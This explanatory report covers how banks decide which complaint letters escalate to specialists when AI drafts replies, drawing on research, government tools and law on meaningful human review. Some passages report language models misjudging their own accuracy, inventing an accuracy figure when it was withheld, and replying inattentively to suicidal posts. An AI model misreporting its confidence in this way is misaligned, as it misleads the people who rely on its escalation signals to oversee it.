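So far the lawyers' catch rate has stayed the same however many letters they receive. Suppose instead that they have 17 hours a week for escalated letters. With 68 letters, they can spend 15 minutes on each. Suppose this is enough to catch 80% of problems, or about 15 of the 19. The bank then loosens the trigger until it flags every real claim and 20% of ordinary letters. The lawyers now receive 216 letters and have less than five minutes for each. If each minute of review reduces the remaining chance of missing a problem by the same percentage, their catch rate drops to 40%. The trigger's recall has risen from 95% to 100%, but the lawyers now catch 8 of the 20 problems, down from about 15.

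The assumption about extra minutes comes from Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, who model a team that checks AI drafts while other work waits. Their reviewers check a draft only if its risk exceeds a threshold. That threshold, much like the one above, is the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of review effectiveness and the loss from an escaped error. A long queue raises the cost of reviewer time because each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. In one of their calibrations, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let more drafts through unread when more of them were bad. This is a mathematical result, not field data, but it shows that scrutiny can drop sharply under load even if no reviewer is lazy or biased.

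Faster drafting doesn't necessarily shorten the queue either. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a case takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of cases later come back with an error that takes, on average, more than two hours to fix. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long repairs delay other cases, so waits are longer than before unless the manual workload already fills about 76% of the team's capacity. A bank that wants to know whether its tool has freed any specialist time should count the reopened cases as well as the minutes saved on drafts.

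Reviewers also tire during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise existing deferral systems for assuming that an expert stays equally accurate throughout a session. Their system tracks how many cases the expert has handled and sends fewer as accuracy declines. It beat methods that assume constant accuracy on image-classification tasks, though the fatigue was simulated. The system leaves more cases to the AI as the expert tires, which would be wrong for a court claim. The bank can instead hold the letter until the morning or give it to a second lawyer.

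*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on review time, for example 100 hours a week. Harder cases take more of those hours, so the team completes fewer cases rather than rushing. The rest wait in a visible queue, which managers have to deal with by hiring, narrowing a trigger or openly accepting a delay. For a complaints desk, this is clearly better than a hidden drop in quality, provided someone sorts the queue by legal deadline.

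### Why "vulnerable: yes or no" doesn't work

In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 49% of UK adults showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. Among unemployed adults, the figure was 76%. If the bank's customers resemble UK adults in general, a perfect yes-or-no trigger would send about 490 of the week's 1,000 letters to the vulnerable-customer team. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 120 hours. All 490 would carry the same flag, so the team wouldn't know which to open first.

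The FCA treats vulnerability as "a spectrum of risk". Of the adults with any characteristic of vulnerability, 63% had characteristics under only one of the FCA's four drivers, 27% under two, 8% under three and 2% under all four. Limiting the trigger to customers with three or four drivers would reduce the 490 letters to about 50. This is a crude test, because a customer in immediate danger may show only one driver, while another with three may manage well with a clearly written letter. The survey's measure also leaves out domestic abuse, because the FCA considered the subject too sensitive to ask about.

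It is better to grade letters by what could go wrong if the customer receives an ordinary reply. Each grade then has its own loss and its own threshold, as in this invented scheme:

| Grade | Example | Loss a specialist could avoid | Threshold at £25 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the reply | "Please use large print" | £20 | None; the analyst handles it |
| Speak to the customer first | "My husband did all this and I can't follow it" | £1,000 | 2.5% |
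| Protect the customer now | "I don't see a reason to carry on" | No sensible price | Any credible sign |

In the first row, a review costs £25 and saves £20, so even certainty would not justify it. The trigger should instead show the analyst what to change, without moving the case. The widow belongs in the second row because she has been bereaved and is arguing with a bank about money. Technical work on classifiers also gives some support for separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, a separate cut-off for each class does better than Chow's single cut-off. Its test used satellite-type sensor images, but errors in the estimates are at least as likely with letters from distressed people.

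### Rules, scores and a model's own judgment

A bank can detect a legal threat in three ways. The simplest is a hard rule, such as "escalate any letter containing *solicitor*, *court* or *sue*". Anyone can read the rule and work out why it fired, and the same letter always gets the same result. But it flags "my solicitor handled the house purchase" and misses "you can explain yourselves to a judge". Hard rules work best on facts already held in a database, such as a recorded bereavement or a payment above a set value.

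A scored classifier is software that learns from letters people have already labelled and gives each new letter a number. It suits the arithmetic above because the bank can move the cut-off when the cost of review changes. It needs enough labelled examples, though, and somebody has to recheck its scores when customers start to write differently.

The third way is to ask a language model whether the letter should go to a specialist. A language model can recognise a threat that uses none of the expected words, but nobody at the bank chose its threshold for escalating. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. The study told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded when the model escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and the smaller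 GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models escalated so often that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. By the same cost rule, a model handling the bank's legal letters should act alone only when it is at least 99.5% likely to be right.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it in about two-thirds of the comparisons. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) likewise notes, from earlier research, that models' assessments of their own answers are informative but imperfectly calibrated. Instructions help somewhat. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. This alone barely changed the smaller Qwen model's choices, but when they also let it reason at length, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 62% to 79%. With further training, it made almost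 perfect decisions as long as it was told how accurate its predictions were. When they removed that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but the bank still has to measure the model it uses, and again after each upgrade. It is safer to have the model give a score and quote the words that caused concern, and to set the cut-off outside the model using labelled letters.

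### Where the trigger runs

The trigger for legal threats should run on the customer's original words, including attachments and call transcripts, as soon as they arrive. Running it on the tool's summaries instead lowers its recall. If the summaries preserve nine in ten legal threats, a detector with 95% recall will catch 95% of 90%, or about 86%, which is 17 of the 20 claims instead of 19. Summaries also lose detail. "I can't carry on like this" can easily become "customer is dissatisfied", and no detector could identify the risk from that.

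A few triggers must run later because they depend on what the tool does. The missing-document trigger needs the list of retrieved files, and a check for admissions of fault needs the draft. Every new message should also go through the intake triggers again. Otherwise the formal letter from the widow's solicitor might go unscreened because it joined an open case that the system had screened a week earlier.

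The model that writes the draft should not be the only detector. If it missed the solicitor on page two when it wrote the summary, it may well miss the same detail when asked about legal threats. The analyst would then see no warning and a summary that agrees, and both would be wrong for the same reason.

A second detector of a different kind helps even if it is fairly poor. For example, a team could add a word list with 70% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, and escalate a letter if either the word list or the original trigger fires. If their mistakes are independent, recall rises from 95% to 98.5%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6.9%. That means about 19 more false alarms a week, costing £465, but it also catches another claim in most weeks. In practice the gain will be smaller, because both detectors often miss the same vague letters.

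Detectors can also fail, for example when a scanned attachment is unreadable or the service times out. The system must record this as "not checked", never as "no threat found", because an unscreened letter still has its original 2% chance of containing a claim, which is above the threshold. Sending every letter to the lawyers during an outage would overwhelm them, so trained analysts should read the originals against a short checklist, and the software should block each reply until someone has recorded the result. For suicide risk, a simple word list on a separate system should keep running throughout the outage.

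If the detector returns "no" for every letter without an error, counting flags makes the failure easy to spot. The desk receives about 200 letters a day and should see about 14 flags, so the chance of a normal day with none is less than one in a million. Partial failure is much harder to see. If recall fell from 95% to 50%, weekly flags would drop only from 68 to 59, which could happen by chance. Reading unflagged letters is the way to detect such a drop. A sample of 200 would contain about two missed claims at 50% recall, and usually none at 95%.

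### Which cases need a person at all

The threshold rule treats a specialist's catch rate as a known number, but people work differently depending on which cases they receive and what information the AI gives them about each one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured this in an online experiment.

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and had no internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true about 70% of the time.

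In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. The researchers used the results to plot how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. They call this curve a sufficient statistic because, if their assumptions hold, it is all they need to know about human behaviour to predict how any division of work will perform. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy a good deal. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure.

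In the second stage, each person in a new group judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies the researchers chose from the curve. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own for comparison.

| Who decides | AI advice shown to the person | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, a person otherwise | Exact estimate | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, a person otherwise | None on the individual statement | 74.7% |
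| AI always | No person involved | 73.3% |
| A person always | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| A person always | Exact estimate | 72.3% |
| A person always | None on the individual statement | 68.9% |

The curve had predicted all five results to within about two percentage points. Dividing the cases between AI and people worked best, and with the cases divided, showing people the AI's advice made no detectable difference. The advice helped only when people had to decide every case, and then giving it in three levels worked as well as giving an exact figure. A further analysis found that participants failed to follow good advice mostly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. They gave the AI's estimates roughly the weight they deserved.

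A complaints desk can't copy the cut-offs of 33% and 69%. The experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally, but a missed legal claim costs the invented bank 200 times as much as an unnecessary review. The researchers could also correct the AI's confidence because they knew the right answers, whereas the drafting tool may be confident about the widow's case only because its search missed the phone note. An analyst with access to the call records knows where to look for information the tool has never seen, so there is a better reason for human review here than in the experiment.

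A drafting tool most resembles the policy in which a person always decides after seeing the AI's estimate, and that policy looks worse as AI improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues combined the original curve with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people decided every case with its advice. The best division would send people 13.9% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat Sol alone by less than half a percentage point. They ran no new trial with people to confirm this. If the prediction holds for complaints, a bank that needs an analyst's approval on every letter will gain little from a quick look at each one, and should put most of its analysts' time into letters where the tool's confidence is low or the file is incomplete.

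## How well software detects the triggers

The invented bank's trigger has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Few organisations publish such figures for a detector in daily use. The best public ones come from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, write to their case managers through an online journal, and software checks about two million of these messages a month for signs that someone may come to harm. In 2024, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the software had a recall of 79.7%, meaning it missed about one urgent message in five. Its precision was 15.3%, which is five or six false alarms for every correct flag.

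The tool searches each message for words and phrases, gives each one a weight, and flags the message if the result passes a threshold. DWP set the weights using 53,635 messages that staff had marked urgent and about 5.4 million others. If 1% of live messages are urgent, roughly the share in that data, the tool would flag about 104,000 messages a month, of which about 16,000 would be urgent, and would miss another 4,000 urgent ones. Its false-alarm rate would be about 4.5%, close to the invented bank's.

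The recall figure may be too high. DWP acknowledges that the staff who marked the urgent messages flagged only those containing particular key words, so the data may count other urgent messages as non-urgent. A detector trained on such labels partly learns to look for the same key words. If DWP measured recall against similar labels, the true figure is lower. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that case managers read every message anyway. A missed flag therefore only delays help. At a complaints desk where analysts read only the summary, nobody may ever see the sentence that should have triggered escalation.

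An older system at IBM had almost the same recall but far lower precision. *What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers?* (2019) trained software on 2.5 million support tickets to predict which problems customers would escalate. About 10,000 of the tickets, or 0.4%, had been escalated. The software caught 79.9% of these, but *Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2020) gives its precision as 1.65%, or about 60 flagged tickets for each real escalation. It was still useful because support staff looking for risky tickets had 81% fewer to read. It would be much less useful if each flagged letter went to a lawyer charging £25. Later work with more information about each ticket did considerably better.

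### What word lists miss and wrongly flag

Simple word lists are still common, but they can flag minor complaints and miss much more serious ones. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) gives a sample list for spotting unfair, deceptive or abusive practices at US financial firms. It includes "not fair", "tricked", "misled" and "lied". Such a list would flag "It's not fair that the branch shuts at four" but miss "Your colleague told me there was no exit fee, and you have charged me $600".

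A British bank's lists for hardship, suicide risk and legal threats would have similar trouble with these invented examples:

| Customer's words | What a simple list does | What the customer means |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been walking to work since the 12th" | Misses it | There is no money for the bus |
| "Another £25 charge, wonderful. The children didn't need shoes anyway" | Misses it, or reads it as praise | Hardship, expressed ironically |
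| "Nie stać mnie na ogrzewanie" | Misses it | "I can't afford heating", in Polish |
| "You'll be hearing from my soliciter" | Misses it | A possible court claim, misspelt |
| "Your app is killing me" | Flags a suicide risk | The app is annoying |
| "I work at the county court, so ring after five" | Flags a legal threat | A convenient time to call |

Adding "soliciter" to the list fixes one row, but no list can include every way of saying that money has run out, and each new word causes more false alarms. DWP warns that non-standard spelling can make its journal tool inaccurate. This is a particular concern because the tool is meant to find people who need help, and some of them will struggle with writing.

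Some harm is also visible only across several messages. Abusers sometimes use the description field of a bank transfer to reach someone who has blocked them elsewhere. "Thinking of you" can look harmless in one message but not when it comes with the fortieth one-cent payment. *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (2023) describes a detector in use at Australia's largest bank. It combines features of the payment and its text with scores for toxicity and emotion. Vulnerability specialists verify the cases it flags, and the bank retrains it on their findings. When the paper appeared, the detector's developers still wanted it to handle foreign languages better and to use several months of message history.

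### What language models add

A language model can take meaning into account, so it is more likely to get the bus fare and the shoes right. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) has a model answer separate questions about a post, such as whether it contains credible intent, a plan or a hint of farewell, and whether the language is metaphorical. Asking about metaphor separately should help with "Your app is killing me". For indirectly expressed suicidal thoughts, the study used posts written by language models. A good score on such posts is weaker evidence of how well a model would do with messages from real customers, who may write differently.

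*Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024), a study of police incident reports, gives its model instructions that would adapt well to letters. They include examples of evidence that counts, evidence that is inconclusive and evidence to ignore. The model must quote the report and finish with "positive", "inconclusive" or "negative", and any answer without one of these labels is invalid. A bank could highlight the quotations in the inconclusive letters and send them to an analyst, whose check takes much less time than a specialist's review.

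A system should treat a missing label as invalid, because a default label can hide a serious case. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested small open models on 2,000 software bug reports, and its code recorded any answer without a recognisable label as "Minor". Before training on the task, Llama 3 had 1,276 reports recorded as "Minor" and Qwen 2.5 had 1,353, possibly in part because of this default. After training, both models used the whole scale, but neither found the "Critical" reports reliably. A complaints system with the same kind of default would record "no risk" for a suicidal customer if the model's answer was garbled.

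Average accuracy can also overstate how well strong models handle the cases that matter. *CompliBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell when one side of a service conversation had broken the company's guidelines. GPT-5 was very accurate on compliant turns but weaker at finding violations, and most of the other models had the same gap. A much smaller model trained for the task found more violations than GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and may have narrowed the gap. Overall accuracy would still be the wrong test for the bank, because software that never flags anything would be right about 98% of the bank's letters.

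Even a correct flag, passed to the drafting tool, does not guarantee a suitable draft. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examined models' replies to posts expressing suicidal thoughts. On one set of Reddit posts, 49.2% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were inattentive to the person. The share rose to 67.2% when the model received only a classification of the risk with the post, and fell to 0.7% when it received guidance on how to respond.

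### Angry customers and failing chatbots

Research on complaints has often measured how strongly people complain. *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media* (2021) sorted posts into four levels, from no explicit reproach up to blame. *Analyzing the Intensity of Complaints on Social Media* (Fang, Zong and colleagues, 2022) scored 3,103 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo for intensity and found that software could estimate the scores accurately. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, and neither measures whether a complaint to a bank needs human review, since a furious letter about a £5 fee would rank above the widow's polite one.

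Work on handing a customer over from a chatbot to a person has a similar limit. *Time to Transfer* (2020) trained software to monitor a conversation and predict when the chatbot would fail, for example because the customer was getting upset. Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, predicted customer satisfaction at the same time. Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, added the customer's state and the cost of staff time, and improved existing methods on four real-world datasets. All three look for conversations that are going badly, so they could miss a customer who is having a pleasant exchange with the chatbot but has 14 days left to reply to a court claim.

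The scoring in *Time to Transfer* treats a slightly early handoff as partly right. A bank could usefully score its own triggers the same way. If a customer's third letter about the same charge would justify escalation, escalating at the second is a small mistake, while waiting for the fifth is a serious one.

Detection in phone calls is harder to assess from public evidence. PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying and supporting customer needs* (January 2025) reported that the department's most senior official saw turning calls into text as a way to identify serious risks of harm. This was an ambition, and the article gave no test results. Any such detector depends on the transcript, so it will miss the trigger if the software transcribes "I can't cope" as "I can't cook".

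### Triggers without a public test

There appears to be no public test of how well software detects legal threats or mentions of a regulator in complaint letters. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reviews research on the large public complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Researchers have used the database to find topics, sort complaints by product, predict outcomes and study fraud, but the review lists no work on either trigger. The database would not suit such a test well, because everyone in it has already gone to a regulator. There also seem to be no published recall figures for detecting financial hardship in customers' letters.

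A supplier's promise of 95% recall on legal threats therefore has no public benchmark behind it, and the bank has to test the software on its own letters. One week of letters is too small a sample, because if the detector catches 19 of the week's 20 legal claims, its true recall could still be as low as 75%. After ten weeks and 200 claims, the margin of error around 95% would be about three percentage points. The test also has to include unflagged letters, because measured recall will be 100% if the bank looks for claims only among the flagged ones.

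### The DWP letter scanner

DWP also scans paper post for signs of vulnerability, so its system is a close public counterpart to a trigger on complaint letters. The *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers about 25,000 documents a day. These are mostly letters that people write themselves, since "whitemail" roughly means anything other than a DWP form. The software converts each one to text, including handwriting, and removes personal data. A model called BART then estimates how well the letter matches each of eight themes, including financial hardship, domestic abuse, and suicide and self-harm. BART is small and old by current standards, with about 406 million parameters. It was not trained on labelled letters for this task.

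Each day the scanner produces a list of document numbers and themes. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases to the teams that pay each benefit or give extra support. Staff on those teams can open the original letter and decide what to do. Letters without a flag go to a second tool, which sorts them by subject, such as a change of address. DWP says the scanner does not influence benefit decisions and that ordinary casework continues alongside it.

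The published testing of the scanner is limited. Developers used at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and DWP reports no failures. But a detector that misses 18% of letters on a theme would still catch all 15 about one time in twenty, and real letters are probably harder. After launch, staff reviewed the output every day and adjusted the thresholds, which DWP says improved precision. If they reviewed only flagged letters, they could not have found the ones the scanner missed. DWP has published recall and precision for the journal tool, but its record for the scanner includes neither.

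DWP says it removes protected characteristics before the analysis so that the model can't use them. But disability, a protected characteristic in UK law, is also one of the most common reasons someone needs extra help. If the redaction removes "since my stroke", the model loses the best evidence in the letter that the writer needs help.

Outsiders have learned little more. When a member of Parliament asked in February 2025 how effective the scanner was, a minister replied that it had been widely adopted for its positive effect on customers, but gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). The Independent reported that DWP wrote in its data protection assessment that the people whose letters it scans "do not need to know" about their involvement. The charity Turn2us objected to the lack of transparency.

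DWP listed the scanner as in production in November 2025. A year later, a cyber attack took down the department's online services, and ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reported on 1 December that there was no date for restoring them. The outage probably suspended the journal tool. Paper letters don't depend on the website, so the scanner may matter more than usual if it is still running.

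Even a good detector helps only if someone acts on the flag. In June 2026 Daphne Hall, a welfare adviser, told the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2026) inquiry that she welcomed a new banner showing a claimant's needs at the top of the journal screen, but had seen cases where an account had a vulnerability marker and "it has not been taken note of".

### When customers write with AI

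Detectors now have to process letters written with the help of AI. In its evidence to the Mills Review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. The sample was small and came from people already in a dispute, so the share among first letters to a bank may be quite different. Some submissions cited laws, regulations or past ombudsman decisions that do not exist. Firms told the service that they were receiving similar letters, although these were not yet causing them major operational problems in early 2026.

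Ombudsmen elsewhere describe the same thing. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* reports that complaints to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) passed 30,000 between January and March 2026, up 23% on a year earlier. AFCA said that complaints written with AI sometimes use legal arguments that don't apply in Australia, but did not say how much of the increase was due to AI. Reana Steyn, head of South Africa's National Financial Ombud, said in March 2026 that complaints which once took a paragraph or two now run to 150 pages. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* reports that these complaints often cite fake cases, which her staff still have to check.

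Tone matters more than length for a legal-threat trigger. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, describes "stridently worded legal threats" in complaints to schools, health services and public bodies. A customer who only wants a £12 fee back may now send a letter that cites three statutes and sets a 14-day deadline, with no intention of suing.

Suppose such letters push the bank's false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%. The trigger still catches 19 of the week's 20 legal claims, but it now flags 294 ordinary letters instead of 49. The lawyers receive 313 letters, and precision falls from 28% to 6%. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 78 hours a week. If the lawyers have only the 17 hours from the earlier example, they get just over three minutes per letter. On the same assumption about how review time affects accuracy, they would catch about six of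 the claims, down from 15. The trigger's recall would still be 95%, so a dashboard with only recall on it would not show the problem.

A rise in the false-alarm rate to 30% is a pessimistic case. If 35% of ordinary letters are AI-assisted and the rest set off the trigger as often as before, about three-quarters of the AI-assisted ones would have to set it off to reach 30%. A word list that includes "Act" and "legal action" could flag that many. A detector that checks for signs of a real claim might flag only a fifth of them, which would put the false-alarm rate at about 10% and precision at 16%. No ombudsman has published the figure needed to tell which estimate is closer, but a bank can get it by tracking precision every month.

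Even at 6% precision, a flagged letter is far more likely to contain a claim than the 0.5% threshold requires, so raising the cut-off isn't justified on cost. It would be better to add a quick first check by a trained analyst, who looks for a real dispute, a named solicitor or a stated intention to sue. The analyst shouldn't dismiss a letter before claim just because a chatbot wrote it, since the customer can still sue and the bank still has to reply in time.

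AI can also hide some triggers. A customer who types "I can't carry on like this" into a chatbot may end up sending "This matter has caused me considerable distress", which could easily fall below the cut-off for suicide risk. This danger is plausible but unmeasured, and it is a good reason to ask for the customer's own account. Ombudsman Western Australia has added a line to its complaint form asking people to say what happened in their own words (*AI in complaints*).

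### Why a bank can't discount these letters

AI helps many people make valid complaints. Harris says it makes a significant difference to some vulnerable and neurodivergent consumers, who can use it to describe complicated experiences more clearly and confidently. Buck (2026), writing from the industry's side in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, objects to letters that look far more authoritative than their evidence justifies, but accepts that AI helps consumers express legitimate concerns.

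Better-worded complaints may also succeed more often. Shin and Kim (2023) studied complaints in the CFPB database and found that firms more often granted relief when a complaint was probably AI-written. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the rates as 56% and 37%, while *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 42.9% and 36.4%, perhaps from a different version of Shin and Kim's paper. The wording probably accounts for some of the difference, because when Shin and Kim had ChatGPT rewrite real complaints, readers' ratings of the chance of compensation rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. People who use AI may also have stronger cases or be more persistent.

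Software that recommends outcomes seems less easily swayed by writing style, though not immune to it. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI rewrite 1,000 complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social backgrounds. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. Changes to the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as style, and the rate of monetary awards differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. A trigger with a cut-off probably has the same weakness, and will escalate some letters and clear others because of how the customer phrased them.

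Rewriting every letter in one plain style before screening it would not solve this. In Priest's test, rewriting shrank the gaps linked to education and social status by about 90% for one model, but did not make individual decisions more stable. Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample of the rewritten complaints, and one flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7% as containing a change that could affect the remedy.

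A bank could also buy software that estimates whether AI wrote a letter, and move suspected ones down the queue. That would penalise the people Harris describes, and it would not show whether a complaint is justified. If the widow had used a chatbot's help and her letter had cited a nonexistent "Bereaved Account Holders Act", a lawyer could dismiss the Act in two minutes, but the bank would still have to find out what its employee promised her on the phone.

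## When a person's approval counts: law, inspections and lawsuits

At the invented bank, about 930 of the week's 1,000 letters set off no legal-threat trigger, and most of the replies go out on an analyst's approval alone. Suppose the widow's letter is one of those 930. The analyst reads the summary and the draft rejection, then clicks "approve" after 40 seconds without opening the letter. The bank will log this as a decision by a named person. Lawmakers and courts in several places have had to work out whether a person really made the decision in cases like this.

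### The UK test

The UK GDPR has special rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Under Article 22A, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, says that a person must be able to influence the decision before the organisation applies it, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". If the person applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate, the decision is still solely automated.

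The ICO's detailed guidance on the new law was still a draft in June 2026. The ICO published the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May. It will withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one. The new guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI.

The draft says more than earlier guidance about the reviewer's abilities. According to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the reviewer needs enough training and expertise to understand how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong. The reviewer must be involved before the decision takes effect, and ad hoc spot checks are not enough. For example, a manager who rereads one in twenty letters after the bank has posted them is doing useful quality control, but this doesn't count as human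 involvement in those decisions.

Failing the test does not by itself make a decision unlawful. UK law now allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention. But a bank that wrongly believes its analysts are making the decisions will probably not have set up these safeguards.

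The law is stricter when a significant decision relies on health information or other especially sensitive data. A solely automated decision then needs the person's explicit consent or one of a few narrow legal grounds. This is a problem for complaints desks because vulnerable customers often mention an illness in their letters. If a customer writes that depression stopped her opening her statements, and the analyst approves the rejection without reading it, the bank may have had no lawful way to make that decision.

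Whether refusing £340 is "significant" depends on the customer. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the draft treats some decisions, such as freezing a bank account, as significant for some people and not for others. The draft encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart. A bank would struggle to claim that confidence, because software is poor at detecting hardship in letters. The draft excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as declining a type of payment card, but a language model that weighs up a complaint does more than apply a set rule.

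### When the score is already the decision

An EU court has gone further and held that a decision can be made before the file reaches the person who approves it. In that case, a bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in outline because it treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

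The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The lender would then have to give an explanation it could not give, because SCHUFA knew how the score worked and would have no duty to explain it.

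The same reasoning could apply to a bank in Dublin that buys a drafting tool. If the tool recommends an outcome and analysts nearly always follow it, the recommendation itself may count as the decision, no matter who signs the letter. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show whether analysts are reviewing the letters. Suppose each complaint has two possible outcomes, and the tool and an analyst, working separately, would each choose the right one 95% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 90.5% of letters, and the analyst would override about 95 recommendations in 1,000. An override rate of two in 1,000 would therefore need explaining. The cause might be innocent, since an incomplete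 file can mislead both the tool and a careful analyst in the same way. A very low override rate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that analysts are approving letters without reading them.

In another European case, Uber had removed several drivers from its app for alleged fraud and argued that employees had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. A bank could easily face the same problem if its only evidence of human review is a list of user names and times.

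### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations and people make the decisions. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

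The requirement to be "aware" is weak. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A warning banner on the analyst's screen might satisfy the wording of Article 14 without getting anyone to open the widow's letter. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

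These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, public benefits and asylum, but not complaint handling. A tool that only drafts replies to complaints would therefore normally fall outside Article 14 even after 2027, though the GDPR would still apply to it.

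### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decision-making, *Senate Bill 26-189*, puts the burden of proof on the organisation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, including a job applicant. The law leaves it to the Attorney General to determine when a score has influenced a person who also looked at other things.

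The first draft of the rules, in August 2026, offered two tests for whether an output had influenced a decision and asked the public to choose. The stricter one, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes it, presumed influence if the output was about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome matched it. An employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that this test would catch cases where a person had reached the same conclusion from separate evidence. It preferred the other test, under which the output had to be a "substantial factor".

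The objection has some merit, because two people can agree without influencing each other. But an employer knows far more than a rejected applicant about what its managers read, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence.

The Attorney General adopted the final text on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Rule 6.2 covers outputs that rank, score or classify a person or make a recommendation about them. If the employer looks at such an output before or while making a hiring decision, the law presumes that it materially influenced the result. As worded, the presumption applies whether or not the manager agreed with the output.

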